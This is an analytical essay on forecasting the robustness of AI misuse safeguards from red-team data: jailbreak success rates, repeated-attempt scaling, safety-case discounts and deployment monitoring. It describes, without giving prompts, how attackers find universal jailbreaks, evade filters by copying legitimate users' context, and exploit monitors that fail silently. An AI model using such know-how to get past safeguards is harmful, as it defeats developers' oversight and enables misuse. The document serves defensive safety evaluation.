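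None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and none let the prompts change between test and use. The method also works better when many prompts each have a small chance of causing the failure, because a test of 1,000 prompts can then reveal the pattern. If only one conversation in a million can cause the failure, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include one, and the ten highest scores will come from unrelated prompts.

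## Forecasting resistance to attackers from red-team results

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues apply only to attackers who don't adapt. Forecasting how well a safeguard will resist people determined to break it requires red-team results instead. Often, no red-teamer succeeds in breaking the strongest safeguards.

### What a test with no successes proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

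(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a hundred failed attempts in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after a thousand, 0.3%. (FAR.AI's interval gives about 0.4% for a thousand because it is two-sided.) Showing that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

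FAR.AI used the same rule to calculate its minimum cost of about $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak in the strongest models. Timm and colleagues assumed that the attacks they tried could have contained the equivalent of three universal jailbreaks, and worked out what an attacker would then spend on average to find one. The minimum is the same wherever they found none, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest. Because it is also an average, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending less than a tenth of $14,200, even if that were exactly the true average.

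The rule also holds only if the grader detects every success. If it detects only a share *r* of them, the limit rises to 3/(rn). FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of the successful replies in its validation sample, which would raise the limit for single replies to about 3.9/n.

Independence is harder to guarantee. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make a test that finds no failures look far more reassuring than it is, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Red-teamers often try variations on the same few ideas, which raises the limit just as AdvBench's near-duplicate prompts do. However many attempts fail, the rule gives no limit for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

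### From attempts to hours

Hours are often a better unit than attempts for human red-teaming, since each message builds on the last. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. When none are found, the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/*T*. Anthropic's red-teaming found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, so a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours was still plausible.

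That limit is a bad case rather than a forecast. A forecast has to average over all the rates the test leaves plausible, which requires a prior that states how likely each rate seemed before the test. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this calculation for safety-critical software that had run for a long time without failing.

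The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. After *T* hours without a jailbreak, the probability density for λ is Te<sup>−λT</sup>. The chance of none in the next *t* hours is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> Te<sup>−λT</sup> × e<sup>−λt</sup> dλ = T/(T + t),

so the chance of at least one is

t/(T + t).

A safeguard that has survived *T* hours therefore has an even chance of surviving another *T*. Littlewood and Strigini also give a more general formula, which makes the chance of at least one failure

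1 − [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]<sup>a</sup>.

Here *a* is the shape of the prior, and *b* acts like extra hours of clean testing. The flat prior has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* to one half treats rates near zero as more likely before any testing, which favours the safeguard.

The table applies both priors to Anthropic's public demo, which followed the 3,000 hours of red-teaming. It uses both the narrower and the broader count of the effort in the demo.

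| Further hours of attack | Chance of a universal jailbreak, flat prior | Chance with a shape of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 55% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 52% |

The bypass in the demo was unsurprising given the test results alone, because even the most favourable figure in the table is one in three.

A developer with good evidence from elsewhere could justify a more optimistic prior. If that evidence were equivalent to 10,000 hours of clean testing (a = 1, b = 10,000), the chance of a bypass in 3,700 hours would fall to 22%. But the record of other systems is evidence against such a prior, since AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. An assessor who can't defend a single prior can calculate the result for a range of priors and report the worst. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad,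 2025) works out such worst cases for software that has to keep running without failure.

The calculation treats the demo as a continuation of the earlier test, but the two differed in several ways.

| | Earlier test | Public demo | Likely effect on the chance of a bypass in the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Prototype that refused too much | Cheaper revision that refused less | Higher, if the revision was weaker |
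| Questions to answer | Ten | Eight | Higher |
| Subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical | Higher, because one technique had less to cover |
| Hours counted | People who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked three times | People who passed at least one question | Unclear |
| Duration | Two months | One week | Lower, if good attacks take weeks to develop |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day | Unclear |

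### Attackers learn, and more of them arrive

The formula also assumes that an hour of attack is equally productive whenever it happens, but the demo's results suggest otherwise. All four successful participants finished on the last two of the seven days. If effort and the success rate had been constant, the chance of all four finishing that late would have been (2/7)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.7%. Counting only from the third day, when Anthropic announced the prizes, raises it to 2.6%. Participants probably learned as they went, but more of them may also have been working by the end of the week, and getting through all eight questions took time.

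If attackers learn as they work, each attacker's later hours in a test are more informative than the first ones. Three thousand hours from twenty people who each work for a month are therefore stronger evidence than the same total from a thousand people who each try for an afternoon.

After release, attack hours also accumulate without limit. Suppose that people spend 1,000 hours a week attacking a safeguard that survived 3,000 hours of testing. With the flat prior, the chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak reaches 50% after three weeks and 95% after a year. With a shape of one half, the chance after a year is 77%. Doubling the pre-release testing to 6,000 hours would lower the one-year chance under the flat prior only from 95% to 90%.

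These forecasts cover the first discovery of a jailbreak. How many people then get harmful answers depends on how quickly the method spreads and how soon the developer fixes it. AI Frontiers notes that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

A simple formula shows how much the speed of repair matters. If attackers take an average of *g* days to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the developer takes *d* days to fix it, then a working jailbreak exists for a share of the time equal to

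d/(g + d).

If attackers need 60 days to find a way past the safeguard and the developer needs 3 days to fix it, the safeguard can be bypassed 5% of the time. If the fix takes 30 days because nobody reported the problem, it can be bypassed 33% of the time. The red-team result would be the same in both cases.

### What software reliability and bug bounties add

Patching should also make the next jailbreak harder to find. Software engineers have measured a similar effect for decades with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict when the next one will occur. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. That is 3.6 times as long, after nearly 12 times as much total testing.

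The returns from testing diminish because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Jailbreaks probably follow the same pattern, with the obvious ones fixed early and each later fix removing less risk.

Reliability models are less suited to predicting what attackers will do. They depend on test inputs resembling those in use, and the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, as Littlewood and Strigini warn. Attackers also search for faults that ordinary users would run into only by accident, so a skilled person might take a week to find a weakness that would take thousands of years to appear by chance. Other people can then use that weakness every day.

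A fix can also introduce a new fault. Most reliability growth models ignore this possibility, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it can't be ignored in safety-critical work, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. For a safeguard, failure-free test hours from before a classifier was retrained should therefore count for less than those since.

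In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts are now whether the test software and the method of judging results are trustworthy. Automated red-teaming has the same problem. If a million machine-written attacks all failed, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be three in a million, but an undetected grading error or a missing type of attack could easily matter more than that.

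Bug bounties more closely resemble the situation of a safeguard under attack. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes their supposed benefit as gradually exhausting the flaws that people can discover. A count of reports doesn't show how far this has gone. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that such counts don't account for how likely attackers were to discover the same flaws. Fifty reports of obscure jailbreaks may protect users less than one report of a jailbreak that criminals were about to find.

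The overlap between two separate teams' findings can be used to estimate how many jailbreaks both teams missed. Suppose one team finds ten narrow jailbreaks and another finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's jailbreaks, so it has probably found about half of all narrow jailbreaks, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. This method needs some successes, so it works for narrow jailbreaks but not for a test in which nobody found a universal one.

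### Repeated attempts at the same request

Some attackers try again when an attempt fails. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team sent an AI system thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

Anthropic's automated test of its revised classifiers had a success rate of 4.4%. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability

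1 − (1 − 0.044)<sup>100</sup> = 98.9%.

But a safeguard may let some requests through every time and block others however often someone tries, so the same 4.4% average can lead to very different results.

| Chance of success on one attempt | Requests answered within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% for every request | 98.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 8.8% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 50% | 50% |
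| Widely spread, with many requests near zero | 48% | 67% |
| 100% for 4.4% of requests, zero for the rest | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The third row uses a beta distribution, a curve that describes how probabilities vary, with parameters of 0.2 and about 4.3. For a given average, the independent calculation always gives the highest result, so 98.9% is the worst case for the developer. A tester has to try each request many times and record each request's results separately to find out which row is closest to the truth.

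Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did this for 159 harmful requests. They tried each request 100 times, fitted a beta distribution to the numbers of successes, and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. If S<sub>n</sub> is the share that succeeded within *n* attempts, the forecast for *N* attempts is

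S<sub>N</sub> = 1 − (1 − S<sub>n</sub>) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>.

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution, and a low value means many requests almost never succeed. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

Across three attack methods, two models and two graders, these forecasts missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request would keep succeeding at its measured rate, missed by 12.04 points. It underestimated attackers' success because it assumed that any request that had failed 100 times would never succeed. The better method's forecasts were also too low in 9 of the 12 cases, though never by more than about 6 points.

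The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous, so a developer that tests only single attempts may prepare for the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse than a trained attacker model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, the random attack succeeded on 93% of requests and the attacker model on 75%.

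The formula implies a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*, after testing up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. The exponent rose steadily with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests stay unbroken and overstate the safeguard's strength.

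Biroli's alternative assumes a different spread of difficulty across requests. Fitted to 100 versions per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger numbers of versions to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and about 2 for the other. The beta method still seems good enough for most purposes at 1,000 attempts, since Feng and colleagues checked it directly at that number, but Biroli's results are a reason not to extend it to 10,000.

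Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, each of these requests could still have a success rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The other grader flagged about 15 times as many replies as the stricter one, but a human check found that only 14% of its flags were right, compared with 79% of the stricter grader's. The method can therefore predict how a grader's count will grow even when the count is badly wrong.

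Both studies describe attackers who vary their prompts at random and learn nothing from the replies, so adaptive attackers may do better.

### Success rate, hours or cost

A developer could extrapolate the attack success rate, the hours to the first bypass, or the cost of a bypass from red-team results to real use.

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if one takes much more effort to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of one model that complies immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts. They therefore measured how much computing an attack takes to succeed on half of all requests. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, an attack that rewrites prompts succeeded on 75% of requests within ten attempts, and one based on fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But the template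 attack took only about half as much computing to reach 50%, so an attacker with little money might prefer it.

Measurements in hours are closer to what a developer wants to know about the first serious bypass, and AISI has published several. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government statement, describes the 40-fold increase AISI found between two models as a rise from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* describes a range of about 30 minutes to five hours between providers. In May 2026, The Star reported that AISI's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

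The time taken to find a single jailbreak is a rough guide to a safeguard's strength. If discoveries come at random, one jailbreak after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. Comparing two safeguards is more informative when their times differ greatly. If two safeguards were equally strong and AISI had timed one attack on each, the second would have a 2.4% chance of taking at least 40 times as long as the first, and a 9% chance of taking at least ten times as long. The gap between providers is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in strength.

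AISI's six hours is the time one specialist team needed to succeed, while Anthropic's 3,000 hours is the total effort of a large group, so the two figures shouldn't go into the same formula.

Cost puts human work, computing and model fees on one scale, but the result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area show how much:

- $24 is FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.
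- $206 is the estimated cost for an attacker who wants just one, tests each attack on a few requests first, and gains little from near-duplicates.
- $954 is the cost for an attacker who skips the quick test and checks every attack in full.

The models ranked in the same order under every method Timm and colleagues tried. Cost is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting what a real attacker will pay.

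| Measure | Best use | What a forecast also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Automated attacks that repeat the same requests | The number of attempts, and how success varies between requests |
| Hours to first bypass | When the first universal jailbreak will appear | The hours and skill of attackers after release |
| Cost of a bypass | Comparing safeguards, or judging which attackers they deter | What attackers can spend, and which tools they already have |

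For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, hours are the most useful of the three, because the first universal jailbreak matters more than the average attempt. The forecast still needs an estimate of how many hours people spend attacking the safeguard after release. A developer could base this estimate on accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the forecast each week as those hours accumulate.

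## Discounting test results in a safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that forecasts like these justify releasing a model. The safeguard may do worse in use than in its test, so the author has to discount the test results. The case holds only if the release would still be acceptable after the discount.

### How published arguments use test results

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a detailed public example. It argues that the company's safeguards are good enough for a model that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It set no numerical target because it lacked solid real-world statistics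 on the risk.

The argument assumes that someone making such a weapon would need a universal jailbreak, and that these are hard to find. The four people who got answers to all eight questions in the public demo spent an average of 50 hours, and none spent less than 33. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, Anthropic expects to notice it and can often fix it within 1 to 10 days. It therefore expects an effective universal jailbreak to be public no more than 10% to 20% of the time.

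This forecast depends on repair speed as much as on red-teaming. If each fix takes 10 days, jailbreaks will be available less than 20% of the time only if people need more than 40 days to find and publish the next one. If each fix takes one day, that threshold falls to four days.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the deployed safeguards might do worse than the tested ones. It had made the deployed classifiers smaller and set them to block fewer harmless requests, real attackers might ask questions that are easier to get answered, and jailbreakers would learn to attack classifiers. It doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects and instead relies on detecting and fixing failures.

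To test its repairs, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could add days. The test was static, meaning the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so the twentyfold reduction probably overstates how well a repair would work once attackers adapt to it.

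Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure a safeguard by the time red-teamers need to evade it. They test account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds time to their score for each ban. A second test determines how much time to add. If finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours and would have led to three bans, and replacing each account takes five hours, the total is 55 hours. An attacker with a cheap supply of accounts would avoid most of the extra 15 hours, so a cautious reader can discount those hours and keep the other 40.

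AISI's guide to safeguard evaluation recommends that developers plan for safeguards to perform worse in deployment. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence and plans how to reassess them after release. It must then explain why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage severe risks, are much less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer will accept. Without a defined limit, a developer has nothing to compare a discounted failure rate with.

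The criteria call for paired thresholds, where a model that reaches a certain level of danger must have safeguards with a matching level of measured effectiveness. Most developers promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The scores date from 2025 and cover written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This may encourage developers to keep their commitments vague.

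### A worked example for ordinary traffic

A developer can calculate a discount for ordinary traffic in six steps. The numbers in this example are illustrative, though the error factors come from OpenAI's forecasts for earlier releases.

The first step is to state the claim. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that no single passing score suits every decision. Decision-makers should state the proposed action, the claim that would justify it, the attacker and test budget they assume, how much uncertainty they accept, and what the evaluation leaves out. Suppose a developer wants to replace its chatbot's model and claims that when a user mentions self-harm, no more than 2% of the new model's replies will break the developer's policy. The claim doesn't cover people who are trying to defeat the safeguard.

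The claim also has to define a failure. For cyber misuse, Anthropic lists types of requests that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to always block, such as requests for help with ransomware, because answering them would benefit attackers far more than defenders. Graders can then count any answer to these requests as a failure.

The second step is to account for sampling error. The developer takes 1,000 recent conversations in which a user mentioned self-harm, has the new model write the next reply in each, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

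An upper limit on the failure rate is valid only if the trials are independent and informative. *False Floors* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that let through no attacks in 130 trials, which seemed to put its failure rate below 2.8%. But many trials were reruns of the same few situations, 30 had no comparison run without the defence, and in another 30 the attack failed even without the defence. That left only ten informative trials, which raised the upper limit to 30.8%.

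The third step is to check that the test matches the product, including its filters, system prompt, languages and conversation lengths. If they differ in an important way, rerunning the test is better than guessing a correction. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, recommends testing the whole route by which users reach the model. In one experiment, two added safeguards seemed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model provider's own blocking accounted for the entire effect. If the provider had changed its filter, the apparent protection could have disappeared.

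*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends fixing the test protocol in advance and checking how much the result depends on particular settings. Otherwise a developer could try several configurations and report the most favorable result.

Fourth, the developer applies the errors seen at past releases. Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, so the developer multiplies its limit by 2 and by 5. Fifth, the developer uses the worst past error, a factor of 21.

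| Assumption | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 replies | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test predicts use perfectly | 0.3% | 30 | Yes |
| Past error of 2 to 5 times | 0.6% to 1.5% | 60 to 150 | Yes |
| Worst past error of 21 times | 6.3% | 630 | No |

The conclusion survives a typical error but not the worst one. How seriously to take the worst one depends on how many past errors there are. If the next error comes from the same source as *k* earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds them all is

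1/(k + 1).

With OpenAI's 60 forecasts, the chance that the next one produces a new record would be under 2%. But those forecasts come from only three releases, and forecasts for the same release share software and traffic. If each release counts once, the chance that the next release produces a new record is one in four. A developer with another kind of safeguard can't simply apply these factors, since Bengio and colleagues note that technical safeguards are not all equally proven in the real world.

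One option for the developer is to run a larger test. If 3,150 conversations produced no failures, even the 21-fold estimate would fall to 2%. With one failure, that estimate would be about 3.2%, so a larger test can also count against release.

The developer could also show that the worst error doesn't apply. OpenAI's 21-fold error probably came from a software bug, and without errors of that kind the worst factor would have been about 2.5, which would give 0.75% here. To use the smaller factor, the developer should confirm that a simulation of its old model matches that model's real failure rates, rather than just say that the bug has been fixed.

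If neither option works, the developer could release the model to a small share of users and measure the failure rate directly.

### Conditions for tightening or withdrawal

The sixth step is to decide before release what evidence would change the decision. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 replies a week from conversations that mention self-harm. The developer could commit to tightening the safeguard if the reviewers find more than 10 failures and to restoring the old model if they find more than 30.

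| True failure rate | Chance of more than 10 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.6% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 88% |
| 2% | 99% |

The lower threshold would reveal a breach of the 2% limit almost immediately, but it would also cause about two unnecessary alarms a year if the true rate were 0.6%. More than 30 failures would be strong evidence of a breach, since a true rate of exactly 2% would produce that many only about 1% of the time.

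Some changes should trigger a new test even if no failures have appeared. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists model updates, prompt changes and new tool permissions among the events that can invalidate earlier evidence. It adds that methods for detecting when evidence has become invalid, and identifying the affected claims, remain largely unspecified. A developer can partly avoid this problem by listing, next to each claim in its safety case, the components it depends on.

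Anthropic committed in 2025 to investigate any meaningful change that could weaken its argument and take corrective action within 30 days, and to reassess the whole argument at least once a year. It named possible responses, such as stronger classifiers and larger bounties, as illustrations rather than commitments. Conditions agreed in advance would have been especially useful in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5.

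### Factors that overlap

A cautious developer may want to apply a separate factor for every known weakness of its test. Suppose it multiplies the 0.3% by 5 for past errors, 1.5 for changing traffic, 2 for evaluation awareness and 1.25 because its grader misses a fifth of failures. The result is 5.6%, well over the limit.

Discounting the results further for changes in traffic and for the model's ability to recognise tests is mostly double counting. The factor of 5 already includes both effects, because traffic also changed after past releases and earlier models could also recognise tests. The developer should add a further factor only if it has reason to think one of these effects has grown.

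The developer still has to correct for failures that the grader misses. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so failures they missed in both places mostly cancel out of the past errors. Multiplying 0.3% by 5 and by 1.25 gives 1.9%, just inside the limit.

Even that figure includes some sampling error twice, because the 0.3% already allows for it and limited samples also caused part of the error in past forecasts. This makes the estimate somewhat too cautious, which is acceptable as long as the developer doesn't describe 1.9% as a precise 95% limit.

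### Attackers need separate claims

The same calculation doesn't work for attackers, because no single factor converts a static attack success rate into an adaptive one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures both rates on the same 100 harmful requests. Without a defence, static attacks succeeded on 33 requests and adaptive attacks on 72, a factor of 2.2. With the layered defence, they succeeded on 11 and 48, a factor of 4.4. Applying the factor of 2.2 to the defended model would predict 24 adaptive successes, half the real number, and applying 4.4 to the undefended model would predict 145, which is more than the number of requests.

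Using a multiplier also means assuming that the failure rate rises smoothly, but the rate can jump as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. A safety case should therefore include separate claims about how long attackers need to find a jailbreak, how quickly the developer notices it and how long the developer takes to fix it.

The earlier formula gives the share of time in which a working jailbreak exists. The time to fix a jailbreak here includes the time to notice it. The table shows illustrative results.

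| Scenario | Days to find a jailbreak | Days to notice it | Days to fix it | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 60 | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Attackers work twice as fast | 30 | 4 | 3 | 19% |
| The fix is difficult | 60 | 4 | 10 | 19% |
| Nobody reports the jailbreak | 60 | 60 | 3 | 51% |

If the safety case allows exposure 20% of the time, it still holds when attackers are faster or a fix is slower, but not when detection is slow. More red-teaming before release would do little to change that.

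Slow detection is mainly a problem for private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought someone planning a weapon was unlikely to find a jailbreak long before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly did. Later evidence weakens this assumption, because experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. The assumption may still hold for less skilled attackers.

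A developer can test each claim separately. Red-teaming provides evidence about how much effort an attack takes, and records of past repairs show how long fixes take. Anthropic planned to test detection by running its monitors on the systems its bounty hunters attack. The developer learns from the hunters' reports which accounts got past the safeguards, and can check whether the monitors flagged them.

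A safety case needs a separate claim that its safeguards are running everywhere they should be, because red-team results can't reveal that a safeguard isn't running. Anthropic treated periods when its output classifiers were down as somewhat worse than a public universal jailbreak, and expected them to be rare. In August 2026 it disclosed that contractors' chats had been running without its biological-weapons filters.

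### Equal scores and different guarantees

Two safeguards can have the same attack success rate but work in different ways that make one much more dependable. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences for an AI agent. The structural pair required a confirmation recorded by the platform before any risky action and checked each action's details against fixed rules. The behavioural pair told the model to ignore instructions from outside sources and filtered for suspicious keywords.

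| | Structural defences | Behavioural defences |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Yin's own test | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attacks in which the model proposed the harmful action | 50% | 23% |
| Attack success in a public banking test | 0.5% | 1.9% |

In Yin's own test, the model proposed the harmful action in half the attacks on the structural defences, and the defences blocked it every time. The behavioural defences depended mostly on the model leaving its proposals incomplete, and another model or a stronger attack could change that.

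The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.8% for both zero results. Only the structural defences stayed below this limit in the banking test. The difference between them and the behavioural defences could still be due to chance (p = 0.056), and the undefended agent failed in only 4.3% of cases. The structural defences also did not significantly improve results in three other sets of tasks.

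The structural guarantee also did not cover everything. All three successful attacks in the banking test changed a password, an action the rules did not properly check. Yin also found that the check on email recipients never ran in the public tests, because the software used different field names from the ones the rules expected. A safety case can give a structural defence a smaller discount, but only for actions its rules cover and after testing that those rules run.

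*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) identifies a limit on safeguards that judge requests by their content and context. Many requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. If an attacker can reproduce everything the safeguard knows about a legitimate user, the safeguard has to treat the attacker and the user alike.

Suppose a filter allows 90% of biologists' questions about a sensitive technique. An attacker who copies those questions, along with the biologists' explanations, will also get answers 90% of the time. Retraining the filter might cut attack success on a set of openly harmful prompts from 5% to 1% without changing that 90% rate. The better test score would not show that the system was safer against this attacker.

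The proposed remedy is to add trusted credentials that are hard to copy and that predict what a person will do with the answer. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted customers are based on a similar idea, but they create a new risk that someone will steal a customer's access.

The argument is sound under its assumptions, but its importance depends on how often attackers can meet them. Keeping up a false identity for weeks is harder than copying one message, and a monitor that reads an account's whole history has more evidence to use. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which derives limits on safeguards from the theory of computation, similarly notes that a proof that errors must exist does not determine how common they are or what resources a successful attack requires. Developers still have to measure both.

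### Checks after release

Labelled samples work well for the self-harm example because the relevant conversations are common enough to collect. For rarer harms, planted cases are a better check on a monitor's recall. Bounty hunters' successful attacks are a useful addition because the developer didn't write them.

Planted cases can also reveal a monitor that has stopped working. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave three reasoning models a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text) to judge each prompt. They used up the limit before giving an answer, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software recorded a default score, so the monitor would have seemed to run normally. Developers should count an empty answer as a monitor failure.

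Drift detection looks for changes in traffic without needing labels. Leong compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set, using the statistic

D = max<sub>x</sub> |F<sub>recent</sub>(x) − F<sub>reference</sub>(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on unchanged traffic.

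The detector caught 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced, after about 40 prompts on average when it used the latest 100 scores. But these were drastic changes, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. On realistically mixed traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the developer recalibrated the detector. An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed, and the classifier may still be as accurate as before.

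*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) monitors whether the share of correct classifier decisions stays above a stated minimum, which is closer to what a safety case needs. A small additional model uses the classifier's internal calculations to estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, and an alarm goes off when low-confidence decisions become too common. The developer then labels some new cases and updates the additional model.

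The method detected all ten simulated attack campaigns in each of ten runs. Updating the additional model brought performance back within the set tolerance in 79 of 100 episodes. In the other 21, the developer would have had to retrain the classifier itself.

However, the typical alarm came only when the attack made up 11.5% of traffic. If users normally ask for help with a weapon in one conversation in 100,000, a hundredfold increase would bring the share to 0.1%. Drift detection is therefore useful for noticing large changes in what users ask, but it can't support a claim about rare and severe misuse.

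Developers should also publish how their forecasts turned out, because discounts for later releases depend on that record. A useful entry would give the forecast, its date, the grader used, the real rate and any changes to the safeguard in between. OpenAI did most of this for GPT-5.4 but has published less for later models.

Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks can be roughly checked in the same way. Anthropic expected them to be available up to 20% of the time, and about nine months later it knew of none. Unless it missed some, the forecast held and may have been too pessimistic.

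### Do discounts block useful models?

A heavy discount can keep a useful model off the market because of a problem that never appears. For ordinary traffic, a developer can often avoid this by running a larger test, since regenerating a few thousand more replies costs little. But a larger test won't help if the safeguard really fails sometimes. At a measured failure rate of 0.5%, a fivefold discount gives 2.5%, which is above the example's 2% limit.

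The developer might then tighten the safeguard, but it would also block more harmless requests. In one experiment in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, the limit for blocked harmless biology requests was 20%, but the upper estimates for two systems were 51.8% and 40.9%. Anthropic's quick retraining raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A safety case should therefore also limit the share of harmless requests the safeguard blocks, and allow for error in that share, because otherwise a developer could meet any limit on harm by refusing nearly everything.

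The discount should also depend on how much harm a failure could cause. For failures that are minor and easy to reverse, it may be enough to allow for an error as large as is typical of past predictions. If one failure could contribute to many deaths, the safety case should hold even with an error as large as the worst past one, and it should include a plan for an even larger one.

The other objection is that these calculations invite false precision. The 6.3% in the example is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a test with no failures and one bad forecast about a model using its browser as a calculator. Anthropic avoided numerical targets for this kind of reason. That made sense for weapons misuse, because nobody knows how many people will try or how skilled they'll be. The argument is much weaker for ordinary traffic, where developers can measure failure rates before and after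 release. A rough discount there at least lets other people see and dispute the assumption the decision depends on, which they can't do when a developer calls its safeguards "sufficient" without giving a number.
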